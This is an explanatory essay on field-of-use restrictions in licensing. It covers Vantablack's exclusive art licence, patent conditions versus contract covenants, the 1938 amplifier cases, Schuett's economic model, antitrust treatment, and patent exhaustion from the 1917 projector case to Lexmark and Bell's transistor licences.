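# Why some technologies carry field-of-use restrictions and others never have

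## What a field-of-use restriction is and how it binds

A field-of-use restriction, or use limit, is a term that permits some uses of a technology and forbids others. Use limits are routine in patent licences, in the agreements under which laboratories share cells and animals, in export licences and in arms sales between governments. They are rare for ordinary goods, and the standard definition of open-source software rules them out. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had a dispute with the Pentagon over a use limit.

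The British company Surrey NanoSystems has supplied Vantablack S-VIS, a coating that absorbs nearly all the light that falls on it, on two sets of terms. An engineering firm that wants a lens housing coated sends in a drawing and a description of the application and gets a quote, according to the company's *Purchasing* page. An artist who wanted the same coating in 2016 could not have it, because the company had licensed S-VIS for works of art exclusively to the sculptor Anish Kapoor. His licence "does not extend to any other sectors", the company said, as quoted in GBH's *Some Artists Are Seeing Red Over a New Black* (2016). The company defined art as anything meant to be observed purely as a work of art, according to Mental Floss' *6 Facts About Vantablack, the Darkest Material Ever Made*. A building could therefore still qualify for the coating, and *Which star architect will be first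 to use blackest of black material?* (Pes, 2016) reported that the company was working with leading architects at the time.

### Use, as against place, quantity, price and resale

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101* (2026), which explain how EU competition law treats technology licences, define a field-of-use restriction as one that limits the licensee to using the technology in "one or more technical fields of application, product markets or industrial sectors". The Commission's example is a moulding process that could make many kinds of plastic product but is licensed only for bottles. The parties can make the field as narrow or as wide as they like. *License Grant and Scope* (Contreras, 2022) lists progressively broader fields for a newly discovered molecule: treating hereditary breast cancer with a drug aimed at variants in two named genes, treating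 any breast cancer, treating any cancer, all human medicine, and all applications, including military ones.

Licences can contain many other limits that look similar to a field-of-use restriction. A territorial limit controls where the licensee may work. An output limit caps how much it may make, whereas a firm whose field of use is bottles can make as many bottles as it likes. A price term fixes what a seller charges, and a resale term (a retransfer term in arms and export deals) governs who may have the goods next. Under a field-of-use restriction, the same person, in the same country, with the same quantity at the same price, may do one thing with the technology but not another.

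A field-of-use restriction is hard to distinguish from a customer restriction when the parties define the field by its customers. Contreras separates fields defined by technical application, such as treating emphysema, from fields defined by buyer, such as makers of amateur radio receivers, but concedes that the two can merge. The Commission watches this distinction because companies can use a field-of-use restriction to disguise an agreement to divide customers. It is less concerned when the product's technical characteristics define the field.

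### What makes a use limit bind

A field-of-use restriction is binding only if it is backed by an intellectual property right, a contract, a public law or the supplier's continuing control over the thing itself. Many deals rely on more than one of these sources, which differ most in whom they bind. In the table, a "stranger" is someone who never dealt with the supplier and holds nothing that it supplied.

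| Source of force | First buyer or licensee | Later holder | Stranger | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property right | Yes | Yes, unless an authorised sale has ended the owner's control | Yes, if the stranger copies or makes the protected thing | Suit for infringement |
| Contract | Yes | As a rule, no | No | Suit for breach, usually for damages |
| Public law | Yes | Yes, within the state's jurisdiction | Yes, within the state's jurisdiction | Prosecution, or loss of a licence |
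| Continuing control | Yes | Yes, while the control lasts | No | The supplier refuses service, or the thing stops working |

A patent owner can stop anyone from making, using or selling the invention, including people who have never heard of the patent. A licence gives one person permission to do so. A 1987 American appeal judgment, reprinted in Contreras, describes a patent licence as "in essence nothing more than a promise by the licensor not to sue". If the promise covers only the invention's use in bottles, the owner can still sue the licensee over any other use. The owner's control over an item ends once someone sells it with the owner's authority, a rule lawyers call exhaustion.

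A licence can contain both scope limits and promises. A scope limit defines what the licensee is permitted to do, and a licensee who exceeds it infringes the owner's right, as someone with no licence would. A promise concerns conduct within that permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. American courts call scope limits "conditions" and promises "covenants". Google's guide to open-source licensing treats the distinction as critical because the remedies differ.

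Blizzard, the publisher of the online game World of Warcraft, forbade players to use bots, programs that play the game for them. A company called MDY sold a bot named Glider. Running any program puts a temporary copy of it in the computer's memory, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had held in 1993 that such a copy can infringe copyright. If the bot ban limited the licence's scope, every Glider user was an infringer and MDY was liable for selling them the program. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) recounts that MDY conceded its customers broke Blizzard's terms but argued that the ban was only a promise. The Ninth Circuit agreed. It held that a licensee infringes only by exceeding the licence's scope in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Otherwise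 a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it.

A supplier that wants more than a contract claim has to tie its use limit to something the underlying right covers. This is easier with a patent than with a copyright, because American patent law lists "use" among the owner's exclusive rights and copyright law does not.

A contract reaches fewer people, because under the rule of privity it binds only those who made it. *Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro 2024) gives the example of growers who sell heirloom rosebushes to a florist on the condition that the florist sells no roses from them in the growers' home state. The florist sells some there anyway, to a wedding planner who knows about the deal. The growers can sue the florist for breach, but they have no contract claim against the planner. They might sue the planner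 for interference with contract if they can show that the planner knew of the agreement and deliberately induced the breach, but that would probably bring them money, when they wanted to stop the sales. A limit on use, such as allowing the roses in gardens but not at weddings, would have the same problem.

Someone who sells half of an estate on terms that nobody hunts there can enforce the ban against every later owner, provided the covenant is on the public record. Courts have mostly refused to let restrictions on movable goods, which lawyers call chattels, bind later owners in the same way. In a 1907 case that D'Onfro discusses, a medicine manufacturer tried to hold a discount reseller to terms that the reseller had known about but never accepted. The court ruled that such a contract "cannot be annexed to a chattel so as to follow the article". Much of the objection is that anyone buying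 second-hand would have to find out what every earlier owner had agreed to. By default, therefore, a buyer of ordinary goods may use them as he likes, within the general law.

The default rule that a seller's restrictions don't bind later buyers has critics, and courts don't always apply it. Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, argue for letting sellers bind later buyers, and suggest that registries and new technologies could give those buyers notice. A few American courts have already allowed this, and *The Availability of Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions in the Wake of Impression Products* (2024) finds that their reasoning rests mostly on a simple analogy with land. D'Onfro opposes such restrictions and thinks courts are allowing them by accident. Her main example is Tamko, a roofing shingle maker whose wrapper carries terms that purport to bind whoever owns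 the house, even someone who bought it with the roof already on. She says Tamko keeps winning because the homeowners' lawyers argue about contract and never raise the property rule.

The artist Stuart Semple objected to Kapoor's Vantablack deal and put a very bright pink pigment on sale to everyone else. Buyers had to declare that they were not Kapoor and that, to the best of their knowledge, the paint would not reach him. Kapoor got some anyway and posted a photograph of his middle finger dipped in it, as 99% Invisible's *Their Dark Materials* recounts. If another buyer passed him the jar, that buyer may have broken a promise, but the doctrine of privity means the promise did not bind Kapoor, who had never made it.

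Public law applies without anyone's agreement, and whoever breaks it answers to the state, whatever the contract with the supplier says. British export control classes Vantablack S-VIS as dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and Surrey NanoSystems has to verify who its clients are and what they propose to do with it. The company does not supply the coating to private individuals. A coated part for space or military use may need an export licence, but the company's liquid paint, VBx2.3, does not need one.

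A supplier that keeps possession of its product may not need a court to enforce a restriction. D'Onfro cites an example from a standard summary of American property law, in which a mother gives her son a diamond ring and forbids him to part with it until he is engaged. The condition is void, but D'Onfro points out that she could have kept the ring until the engagement. Surrey NanoSystems does something similar with its S-VIS coating. It normally applies the coating to customers' parts at its own plant in Britain, so a customer with a new part has to come back and explain what it is for.

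Software gives makers of mass-market goods similar control. Under HP's ink subscription, which D'Onfro also describes, the company monitors the customer's printing, and its software locks ink the plan does not cover, even when the cartridge could print more. HP's lock enforces a quota rather than a use limit, but such a lock works on a second owner as well as on the first.

Technical control fails when people find a way round it, though suppliers can sometimes then rely on public law. MDY's Glider had mechanisms for evading the game's checks, and MDY lost on that point. Reed Smith (2010) reported that the evasion violated the anti-circumvention sections of the US Copyright Act. A supplier's control over its own product also doesn't extend to a rival product. In 2019 the artist Diemut Strebe and an MIT laboratory covered a diamond with carbon nanotubes, grown by a new method, that trapped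 99.995% of light, compared with 99.965% for the original Vantablack. Any artist, including Kapoor, may use that material.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these sources a restriction rests on. *Paint it Vantablack* (2016), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, looked for the right that Kapoor had acquired. It found patents on methods for creating nanostructures, but none specific to artistic use, and raised the possibility that the right rested on a trade secret. The legal basis made little practical difference to other sculptors, who had nowhere else to get the coating.

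### Dividing a market and preventing harm

Money is one of the two main reasons people impose use limits. An owner that works in one field may be willing to license its technology for others if the licensee stays out of its own. Without that assurance, the Commission observes, the owner may refuse to license or charge a higher royalty, and the same applies to fields whose value nobody has yet established. EU law accordingly exempts most such limits from challenge up to a market share of 20% where the parties compete and 30% where they do not. Surrey NanoSystems was dividing its market in this way before it met Kapoor. It already had exclusive licensees in defence and space, according to 99% Invisible. The trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry reported in *Infrared Instrumentation Leader Secures Exclusive Use of Vantablack Coating* that an infrared-instrument maker had also secured exclusive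 use.

The other reason to restrict a technology's use is to prevent harm. Export checks are meant to keep sensitive materials away from dangerous users, even though suppliers lose sales. The purpose of a restriction affects which remedy suits a breach. Damages can often compensate an owner who was protecting a market, because the breach cost them royalties, but they are a poor substitute for someone who wanted the use never to happen.

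One clause can serve both the licensor and the licensee. Surrey NanoSystems justified Kapoor's exclusive licence for Vantablack by saying that the coating needs specialist application and falls under export control. Export control is a reason to be careful about who receives the material, but hardly a reason to choose one artist and refuse the rest. Workload explains that choice better, since more than 400 artists wrote to the company within a couple of weeks of the coating's launch in 2014, and it could not work with them all. The exclusive licence limited the company's work to one artist and gave Kapoor sole use of the coating in art.

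Even a well-founded limit is of little use if nobody can see when someone breaks it. Licences for early-stage compounds often confine the licensee to one disease, Contreras notes, but licences for a nearly finished drug typically do not. Doctors are generally free to prescribe a medicine for any condition, and the company selling it has little means of policing them. So there are five questions to put to any use limit:

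1. Who imposes it: the owner of a right, a seller or a state?
2. On whom does it fall: the first customer only, or everyone who later holds the thing?
3. Is its purpose to divide a market, to prevent harm, or both?
4. How would anyone notice a breach?
5. What follows from a breach: damages, an injunction, prosecution, a cut-off of supply, or nothing?

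## Patents: amplifiers licensed for home radio and not for cinemas

In 1938 the US Supreme Court held, twice in the same lawsuit, that a patent owner may license an invention for some uses and withhold it for others. A manufacturer licensed to sell patented vacuum-tube amplifiers for home radio had sold them to a cinema supplier, and both companies knew the licence did not allow this.

### A home-radio amplifier in an Allentown cinema

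AT&T, the American telephone company, owned the patents on amplifiers that worked in telephony, radio sets and talking pictures. AT&T, General Electric and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) belonged to a patent pool, an arrangement in which several owners combine their patents and license them. The pool gave two AT&T subsidiaries, Western Electric and Electrical Research Products, exclusive licences for commercial sound recording and reproduction, which included cinemas. It also gave non-exclusive licences for private use to about fifty manufacturers, by Justice Brandeis's count.

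American Transformer Company was one of the fifty. Its licence, dated February 1927, covered amplifiers sold for amateur, experimental and broadcast radio reception. The trial judge, Byers (1936), quoted the definitions in *Western Electric Co. v. General Talking Pictures Corp*. An amateur had to be "more than a mere broadcast listener" and to study or experiment with wireless. Experimental reception covered laboratories and schools but not messages received for business. The definitions describe users and their purposes rather than the amplifier, which was a standard type that suited all the fields. The company had to state the limit on a plate fixed to every unit and in its catalogues.

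General Talking Pictures, founded in September 1928, leased sound equipment to cinemas in competition with AT&T's subsidiaries. That November it asked Transformer about amplifiers for theatres, and Transformer replied that its licence did not cover commercial use. In February 1929 Transformer began selling General Talking Pictures the amplifiers anyway. Each amplifier still carried the notice limiting it to home radio, but both companies intended to ignore the restriction.

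The patent owners found out within months. In April General Talking Pictures installed its equipment in a cinema in Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the owners' investigators examined it on the 19th. They took until July to establish whether the circuits used the patents, and the owners sued on 13 September. Byers remarked that the owners could have found the sales two months sooner by checking Transformer's books, which they had access to. A cinema is a public place and a licensed manufacturer keeps sales records, so this limit was far easier to police than one on what people do at home.

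General Talking Pictures said that the owners had consented. Its president testified that he had discussed his business with their executives, including the president of RCA, and that they had tacitly agreed to the purchases. The executives denied this, and Byers was not persuaded. He reasoned that if the company's president had been sure of their consent, he would not have needed the letter he obtained from Transformer in July 1929, which assured him that nobody had objected. Byers added that the defence would have been serious if the owners had knowingly taken royalties on the cinema sales before suing, so an owner that tolerates a breach risks losing the right to sue over it.

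The company's main defence was that it had bought the amplifiers and could use its own property as it pleased. Byers answered that a licensee cannot pass on a right it does not have, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in 1937.

General Talking Pictures then asked the Supreme Court whether a patent owner could restrict a device once it had reached "a purchaser in the ordinary channels of trade". In *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (May 1938), Justice Butler wrote for the majority that the company was not such a purchaser, because it had knowingly bought from a firm with no authority to sell for cinemas. Four weeks later the Court agreed to hear that question again, along with one about the effect of notices fixed to goods. In November it reached the same result without answering either question. Justice Brandeis, who wrote the second opinion, treated the field as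 a limit on the licence's scope. When Transformer made and sold amplifiers for cinemas, the effect was "precisely the same as if no license whatsoever had been granted". Transformer therefore infringed by making and selling them, and General Talking Pictures infringed by using them because it knew the facts.

General Talking Pictures had no contract with the patent owners, so they could sue it only for patent infringement. The Court did not say what would happen if someone bought a properly licensed amplifier in a shop and then used it in a cinema. Courts have generally been less willing to enforce limits on buyers after an authorised sale.

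Justice Hugo Black dissented both times, and Justice Reed joined him in November. The federal government had also supported General Talking Pictures, a lawyer told the Court in the argument transcribed in Lone Dissent's *Automatic Radio v Hazeltine* (1950). Black reasoned that Transformer had the right to make amplifiers and owned the ones it made, so its sales were ordinary sales. If it had broken a promise about which customers to supply, the patent owners could sue it for breach of contract. Black was in effect treating the field limit as a promise, while the majority treated it as a limit on the license's scope.

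Black also thought the buyer's knowledge was irrelevant. He argued that if General Talking Pictures had changed its mind after the purchase and kept the amplifiers out of cinemas, the two companies' state of mind on the day of the sale could not have made them both infringers. Brandeis did not address this example, and it is awkward for the majority, since Transformer could lawfully have sold the same unit to a radio amateur. But Black's rule would have made the exclusive cinema licence nearly worthless, because a cinema supplier would have needed only one manufacturer out of fifty willing to risk a contract suit.

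Black worried more about the power the ruling would give patent owners. So many ordinary articles were patented, he wrote, that owners could "direct and censor the ultimate use" of things people relied on every day. He cited the pool's agreements, in which members protected "fields" for one another across the whole business of modern communications.

### Why an owner charges cinemas and homes differently

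An invented example shows what AT&T and its partners stood to gain. Suppose 100 cinemas would each pay up to $1,000 for an amplifier, 10,000 households would each pay up to $20, and amplifiers cost nothing to make. If the patent owner must charge everyone the same, its best price is $20, which brings in 10,100 × $20 = $202,000. A price of $1,000 would bring in only $100,000, because no household would buy. With two prices, the owner collects $100,000 from cinemas and $200,000 from households, for a total of $300,000.

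The $98,000 gain comes from the extra $980 that each of the 100 cinemas pays. It disappears if cinemas can buy at the home price, which sales like Transformer's let them do. The owner therefore needs a way to keep the two groups of buyers apart, such as a limit in the manufacturer's licence.

In this example, every household and cinema gets an amplifier with or without the limit, so splitting the fields only moves money from cinemas to the patent owner. With only 4,000 households, however, a single price of $20 would earn 4,100 × $20 = $82,000, less than the $100,000 available from cinemas alone. An owner limited to one price would therefore charge $1,000 and give up the home market. With two prices, the owner earns $180,000, and 4,000 households get amplifiers they would otherwise go without. Whether a field limit spreads a technology more widely or just makes some users pay more depends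 on figures like these, which outsiders seldom have.

Patent owners have other reasons for dividing licenses by field. AT&T's subsidiaries were in the cinema business and did not want fifty new competitors. An owner that makes nothing itself may want to license each field to the producer with the lowest costs there. The economist Florian Schuett modeled this last motive and the problems that arise when the boundaries between fields can't be defined exactly.

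### When the boundary is badly drawn

Schuett's *Field-of-Use Restrictions in Licensing Agreements* (2008) models a patent owner whose invention has two equally profitable uses. Two firms want licences, and each is the cheaper producer in one of the fields. If the contract separates the fields cleanly, each firm has a monopoly in its own field, but if the wording is too loose, each may sell in both.

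Demand in each field is p = 1 − Q, where p is the price and Q the total quantity sold. Suppose the specialist produces at no cost and the outsider, which specialises in the other field, has a cost of 0.2 per unit. A specialist alone in its field earns a profit of (1 − q)q from selling q units. This profit is highest at q = 0.5, where the price is 0.5 and the profit is 0.25.

With overlap, each firm chooses its quantity taking the other's as given. The specialist's best response to an outsider selling q₂ is (1 − q₂)/2, and the outsider's best response to a specialist selling q₁ is (0.8 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when the specialist sells 0.4 and the outsider 0.2. The price is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The specialist earns 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the outsider (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.04, so total profit in the field falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

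| | Specialist's output | Outsider's output | Price | Total profit in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields separate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fields overlap | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fields overlap, with the most profitable cap on output | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.2225 |

Most of the loss is waste. The outsider spends 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 making goods that the specialist could have made at no cost, and the lower price accounts for the remaining 0.01. The size of the loss also depends on how much the two firms' costs differ. An outsider whose cost is 0.5 or more can't profitably enter the specialist's field, so sloppy wording does no harm. Unrestrained overlap reduces profits most when the outsider's cost is 0.2, as it is here.

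The owner bears the loss, because firms that expect overlap pay less for their licences. It can reduce the risk by drafting more carefully, for instance by finding out which attributes, such as size or material, distinguish the two fields' products. Overlap reduces profit by 0.05 in each of the two fields, so wording that makes clean separation ten percentage points more likely raises expected profit by 0.01. An owner that can't get the boundary right may instead cap each licensee's total output. Each firm in this example would otherwise sell 0.60 across the two fields. The most profitable cap is 0.45, which recovers a little under half of the lost profit.

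If the licensees cannot tell how carefully the owner drafted the licences, an owner that collects all its money up front has no reason to spend extra on drafting. The licensees expect this and offer less. Schuett's remedy is to make part of the payment depend on output. A licensee produces less when it has its field to itself than when fields overlap, and it pays a larger royalty at the lower output, so the owner earns more when the boundary holds. He therefore expects licences for complex technologies to rely more on royalties.

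In most of Schuett's analysis, a patent owner still does better with field limits than with unrestricted licences, but Schuett assumes that the first bit of care in defining a field costs nothing. If even a rough boundary is expensive to draw, the owner may do better to license every use to everyone. So a technology with many uses is a poor candidate for field limits when its uses blend into one another, or when nobody can list in advance the attributes that separate them. The amplifier suited field limits because any court could tell home use from cinema use, even though the device was the same in both.

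Drafters can shift some of the risk by listing either the permitted uses or the forbidden ones. Field-of-use clauses usually name the permitted field and forbid all others (Meyers 1991, *Field-of-Use Restrictions as Precompetitive Elements in Patent and Know-How Licensing Agreements*). Transformer's licence took this form. A use that neither side foresaw when signing then stays with the owner, whereas under a list of forbidden uses it would go to the licensee.

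### How common the clauses are

Field limits were already routine when the amplifier case came to trial. The parties agreed in the record that it was "common practice" to license an invention in one field and exclude the licensee from another. Later surveys also suggest that field limits were common, though most did not count them separately.

Two of the three studies Schuett summarises do not count field-of-use restrictions separately. Caves, Crookell and Killing (1983) surveyed 22 licensors and 34 licensees in the United States, Canada and Britain, and found that 34% of the agreements barred the licensee from selling outside specified markets, whether defined by territory or by field. Anand and Khanna (2000) examined 1,365 licensing deals from a commercial database, each involving at least one American corporation, and found restrictions on time, product or geography in 37%. They thought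 the true share was probably higher because companies do not always disclose such terms when they announce a deal.

Of the three studies, only Bessy and Brousseau (1998) counted field limits separately. In 46 licences from a survey of French firms, they found that 23 (50%) limited the field of application, 58.7% limited territory, and 87% contained some kind of usage restriction. Even a random sample of 46 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the survey is better evidence that field limits were common than that half of licences had them. All three studies are more than 25 years old, so they are weak evidence about licences signed today.

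### The antitrust objection

Black's complaint about the patent pool is the standard antitrust objection to field limits, that companies that should compete can use them to divide a market. The Michigan Law Review note *Regulation of Business* describes a machine-tool case in which an American court accepted that objection. DeVlieg, a patent owner, had licensed three major patents to several toolmakers. He and his licensees then set up a jointly owned company, Associated Patents, to hold them. Each member could use the patents only in its own carefully defined field and had to hand over any improvement patents it acquired. The court held that this was a combination in restraint of trade under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute.

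In the 1970s American officials were suspicious of licence restrictions in general. According to a later Department of Justice speech, the government's antitrust lawyers had a list, the "Nine No-No's", of practices they considered anticompetitive "in virtually all cases", and it included some kinds of field-of-use licensing.

The current American guidelines start from the opposite presumption. The *2017 Update of the Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property*, issued jointly by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, calls licensing "generally procompetitive" because it lets firms combine complementary resources, as when a patent owner without a factory licenses a manufacturer. The agencies do not presume that a patent gives its owner market power. The guidelines specifically cover field-of-use limits and keep the approach the agencies adopted in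 1995, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ/FTC Issue Final Revised Antitrust-Intellectual Property Licensing Guidelines*. An April 2026 article on Mondaq reports that the Department of Justice has spent the past year arguing that strong patent rights and competition policy complement each other.

The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) renewed the EU's exemption for technology licences from 1 May 2026 until 2038. The exemption has market-share ceilings, but a technology that has not yet produced any sales counts as having a share of zero, which favours new inventions. A licence above the ceilings loses the automatic exemption and needs individual assessment, but it is not presumed unlawful.

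Staying under the ceilings does not protect competitors that divide a market between them. If two competitors give each other exclusive licences in separate fields, the European Commission regards the deal as market sharing, a "hardcore" restriction that removes the exemption from the whole agreement. The Commission also worries that a licensee already competing outside the permitted field with its own technology might retool its factory for the licensed products and let its older line shrink. But a limit does not reduce existing competition if it only keeps a licensee out of a field it could not have entered without the licence.

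Schuett thinks authorities should also tolerate output caps that accompany field limits, because the caps shift production to the firm with lower costs. His model is a shaky basis for that advice because it measures profits and leaves out what buyers pay. In the worked example, the cap raises the price from 0.40 to 0.55, above the monopoly price of 0.50. Even without a cap, buyers have reason to prefer that the fields overlap. Overlap raises their surplus, the gap between what they would have paid and what they do pay, from 0.125 to 0.18 in each field, a gain slightly larger than the 0.05 the firms lose. Defenders of field limits have to reply that without them the owner might license fewer firms or none, as the Commission argues, and that inventors need the profit.

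Schuett concedes that firms can misuse field limits to avoid competing, and he proposes checking whether licensees still sell the older product without the invention. If they do, buyers can buy that instead when the patent owner charges too much for a minor improvement.

By the Commission's reasoning, Transformer's licence is easy to defend. Transformer could not lawfully have sold the amplifiers to anyone without it, so the limit removed no competitor from the cinema business. The pool's internal agreements are harder to defend. RCA had promised to "use care not to enter" General Electric's field with any patented device. If the two companies would otherwise have competed there, such a reciprocal promise would be a hardcore restriction under the EU rules of 2026.

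## Use limits removed by courts and antitrust law: projectors, printer cartridges and the transistor

The 1938 amplifier decisions left open whether a patent owner could enforce a use limit against someone who had bought the goods in an authorised sale. In 2017, in a case about toner cartridges, the Supreme Court held that the owner could not, because such a sale exhausts the owner's patent rights in the item sold. Nobody who later uses or resells that item infringes the patent, whatever conditions the seller attached. The owner can still stop others from making new ones.

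In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), Chief Justice Roberts traced the exhaustion rule to an 1853 decision and, before that, to an older common-law principle. He quoted the English jurist Edward Coke, who wrote in 1628 that a seller's restriction on the later use or resale of goods was void. From 1896 to 1917 and again from 1992 to 2017, American courts nonetheless allowed patent owners to avoid exhaustion by attaching conditions to a sale.

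### Projectors limited to certain films

The first period ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Universal Film Mfg. Co.* (1917). The Motion Picture Patents Company owned the patent on a mechanism that fed film through a projector evenly and without straining it. About 40,000 of its machines were in use in the United States, and nobody in the case disputed that this was the only mechanism that worked.

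In 1912 the company licensed a manufacturer, Precision Machine, to make and sell the projectors. Precision had to fix a plate to each one stating that the buyer could use the projector only with films that contained a second patented invention and came from the company's licensees. The buyer also had to accept any terms the company set after the sale. The company used that clause to charge cinemas a fee that rose with their size. Anyone who removed the plate lost the right to use the projector.

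A playhouse on 72nd Street in New York bought a projector and paid for it in full. The patent on the films expired in August 1914. The following March, a new tenant at the playhouse showed two films made by Universal, and the patent owner sued the tenant, Universal and Universal's distributor the same day. Precision had kept to its licence, unlike the amplifier manufacturer in the 1938 case, so the sale was authorised. The patent owner's claim therefore depended entirely on the plate on the projector.

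Justice Clarke, writing for the majority, held that the plate's restriction had no force in patent law. The patent covered the mechanism, not the films. In his view, it gave the company the exclusive right to use the machine, but no right to require that others use it only with particular materials. An appeals court had upheld a similar restriction in 1896, reasoning that an owner who may withhold an invention altogether may attach any condition to its use. Clarke replied that this confused patent rights, which an owner can assert against anyone, with rights created by private contract. Whether a contract with the buyer could limit the projector to certain films was "a question outside the patent law".

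The company also argued that the public benefited, because projectors sold at close to cost and the profit came from the films. Clarke considered this the strongest evidence against the company, since it meant the company was using its patent to set the price of something the patent did not cover. He estimated that the company had already collected over $200,000, at $5 a machine. The power to set terms after the sale worried him more, because the company could ruin any exhibitor by raising that exhibitor's fee.

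Justice Holmes and two colleagues dissented. Holmes repeated the reasoning of 1896, that an owner may keep a device "wholly out of use" for any motive, and added that the old rule had stood long enough for the law to protect it. His argument is logically neat, but it treats the power to withhold a device as the same as the power to control how buyers use it. Keeping a projector off the market earns its owner nothing, while selling 40,000 of them and then choosing the films gives the owner control of a second industry.

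### Single-use lung kits and toner cartridges

The projector plate imposed what antitrust lawyers call a tie, a condition that requires the buyer of one product to get another from approved suppliers. That left room to argue that other conditions could still be enforced after a sale. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, accepted that argument in *Mallinckrodt, Inc. v. Medipart, Inc.* (1992).

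Mallinckrodt sold hospitals a patented kit through which a patient breathes a radioactive mist so that doctors can take images of the lungs. The kit carried the label "Single Use Only". Hospitals sent their used kits to a company called Medipart, which had them sterilised with gamma radiation, checked them for leaks, added a new filter, tubing, mouthpiece and nose clip, and sent them back. Neither Medipart nor the sterilising firm tested the kits for leftover radioactivity or biological activity. Mallinckrodt called the label a field-of-use licence, with single use as the field, and defended it on health and safety grounds.

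The trial judge held that no such limit could apply to goods after a sale. The Federal Circuit disagreed, reading the Supreme Court's earlier decisions as banning only tying and price-fixing. It held that a sale made on a valid condition did not exhaust the patent. It relied on the 1938 amplifier case and saw no reason why a patent owner that sold its own product should have less power than one that licensed a manufacturer.

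The printer maker Lexmark used this rule to protect its toner sales. It sold cartridges at full price with no conditions, or at about 20% off under its "Return Program". Customers who took the discount signed a contract to use the cartridge once and return the empty only to Lexmark, and a microchip stopped refilled cartridges from working. If the two prices were $100 and $80, a customer who took the discount and then sold the empty for $10 would have paid only $70 overall, and the buyer could refill the cartridge and sell it for less than a new one from Lexmark.

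Remanufacturers bought the empty cartridges and found a way around the chip. They had signed no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement in 2010. Impression Products, the only defendant left when the case reached the Supreme Court, admitted that it had known about the restriction. The Federal Circuit had ruled against it, relying on *Mallinckrodt*.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling and ended the *Mallinckrodt* rule. The Federal Circuit had reasoned that a sale normally gives the buyer authority to use and resell the item, but that a patent owner may hold back part of that authority. Roberts answered that a buyer's right to use an item comes from owning it, not from the patent. A patent adds only the power to exclude others, and a sale ends that power over that item, so the patent owner has nothing left to hold back. The Court applied the same rule to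 cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad, the one point on which Justice Ginsburg dissented.

Roberts illustrated the practical case for the rule with a shop that repairs and resells used cars. The shop needs to know only that its customers own the cars they bring in. If the makers of a car's thousands of parts kept their patent rights after the first sale, any of them could forbid resale and sue the shop. Even if none did, the shop would have to spend money protecting itself against possible lawsuits. Roberts also cited an estimate from Intel that a single smartphone could use 250,000 patents.

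The illustration is persuasive for cars and phones. It fits Lexmark's cartridge less well, because the product was simple, one company had set the terms, and the defendant knew them. The Supreme Court could have enforced limits only against buyers who knew of them, roughly as the Federal Circuit had. It chose instead a rule that doesn't depend on what a buyer knew.

The Court still had to account for the amplifier case. Roberts wrote that the manufacturer in that case had knowingly sold outside its licence, so the patent owner had never authorised the sale and the sale did not exhaust the patent. He gave the example of a manufacturer licensed to sell computers only to individuals for non-commercial use. If it sells one for commercial use, the patent owner can sue it for infringement. If it sells one to an individual who promises not to use it in business but later does, the patent owner has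 no infringement claim. The manufacturer can sue the customer only for breaking the promise. A field limit in a manufacturing licence therefore still restricts what the manufacturer may sell, but patent law no longer enforces it against buyers.

### What a seller can still do

If its contracts were enforceable, Lexmark could still have sued the customers who sold their empty cartridges, but it would have had to sue them one at a time over cartridges worth a few dollars each. Enforcing contracts is more practical for a maker with a few large customers. Mallinckrodt's buyers were hospitals, and a signed agreement with each of them might have given it much of the control that its label could not.

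Sellers can also use technical locks, as Lexmark did until other companies defeated its chip. Or they can avoid selling at all, since only a sale exhausts the patent. Software companies usually license their programs partly for this reason, and some machinery makers used to rent out their machines. IBM only rented its tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, and it controlled 90% of the American market, according to the US Justice Department. The trade magazine *Broadcasting Telecasting* reported in *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents; RCA Licensing Setup May Be Next* that IBM settled an antitrust case in January 1956 by agreeing to sell the machines as well.

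### How Bell licensed the transistor

AT&T, which had kept licensed amplifiers out of cinemas, settled its own antitrust case in the same week. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had by then invented the transistor, which switches and amplifies electric current as a vacuum tube does but is smaller, sturdier and more efficient.

Bell made the first working transistor in 1947, and in January 1949 the government sued AT&T, seeking to break up the company. In 1952 Bell began to license its transistor patents to private companies on standard terms. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes these terms in detail. A licensee paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, which were 5% of a transistor's net selling price until Bell cut them to 2% in 1953. More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended Bell's nine-day course on making transistors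 in April 1952. Over 30 companies took licences. Sony, then a struggling young firm, took one in 1953 and was selling a pocket radio by 1957.

Bell had two reasons to be generous. Its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices during the antitrust case. Its engineers expected other companies to improve the transistor, and Bell, as a large user, would benefit from the improvements.

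None of the terms that Nagler and colleagues report confined a licensee to a particular field. The closest was a waiver of royalties on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices, which made that use cheaper but left others open. This is not proof, because an account of royalties and training could omit a clause on permitted uses, but the range of products that licensees went on to make also suggests that they were not restricted by field.

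The Justice Department charged that an older patent agreement between Bell and other large companies, known as B-2, had instead divided electronics by field, with telephones and communications going to AT&T, radio and television to RCA, and power equipment to General Electric and Westinghouse. Justice Black had objected to much the same division in 1938.

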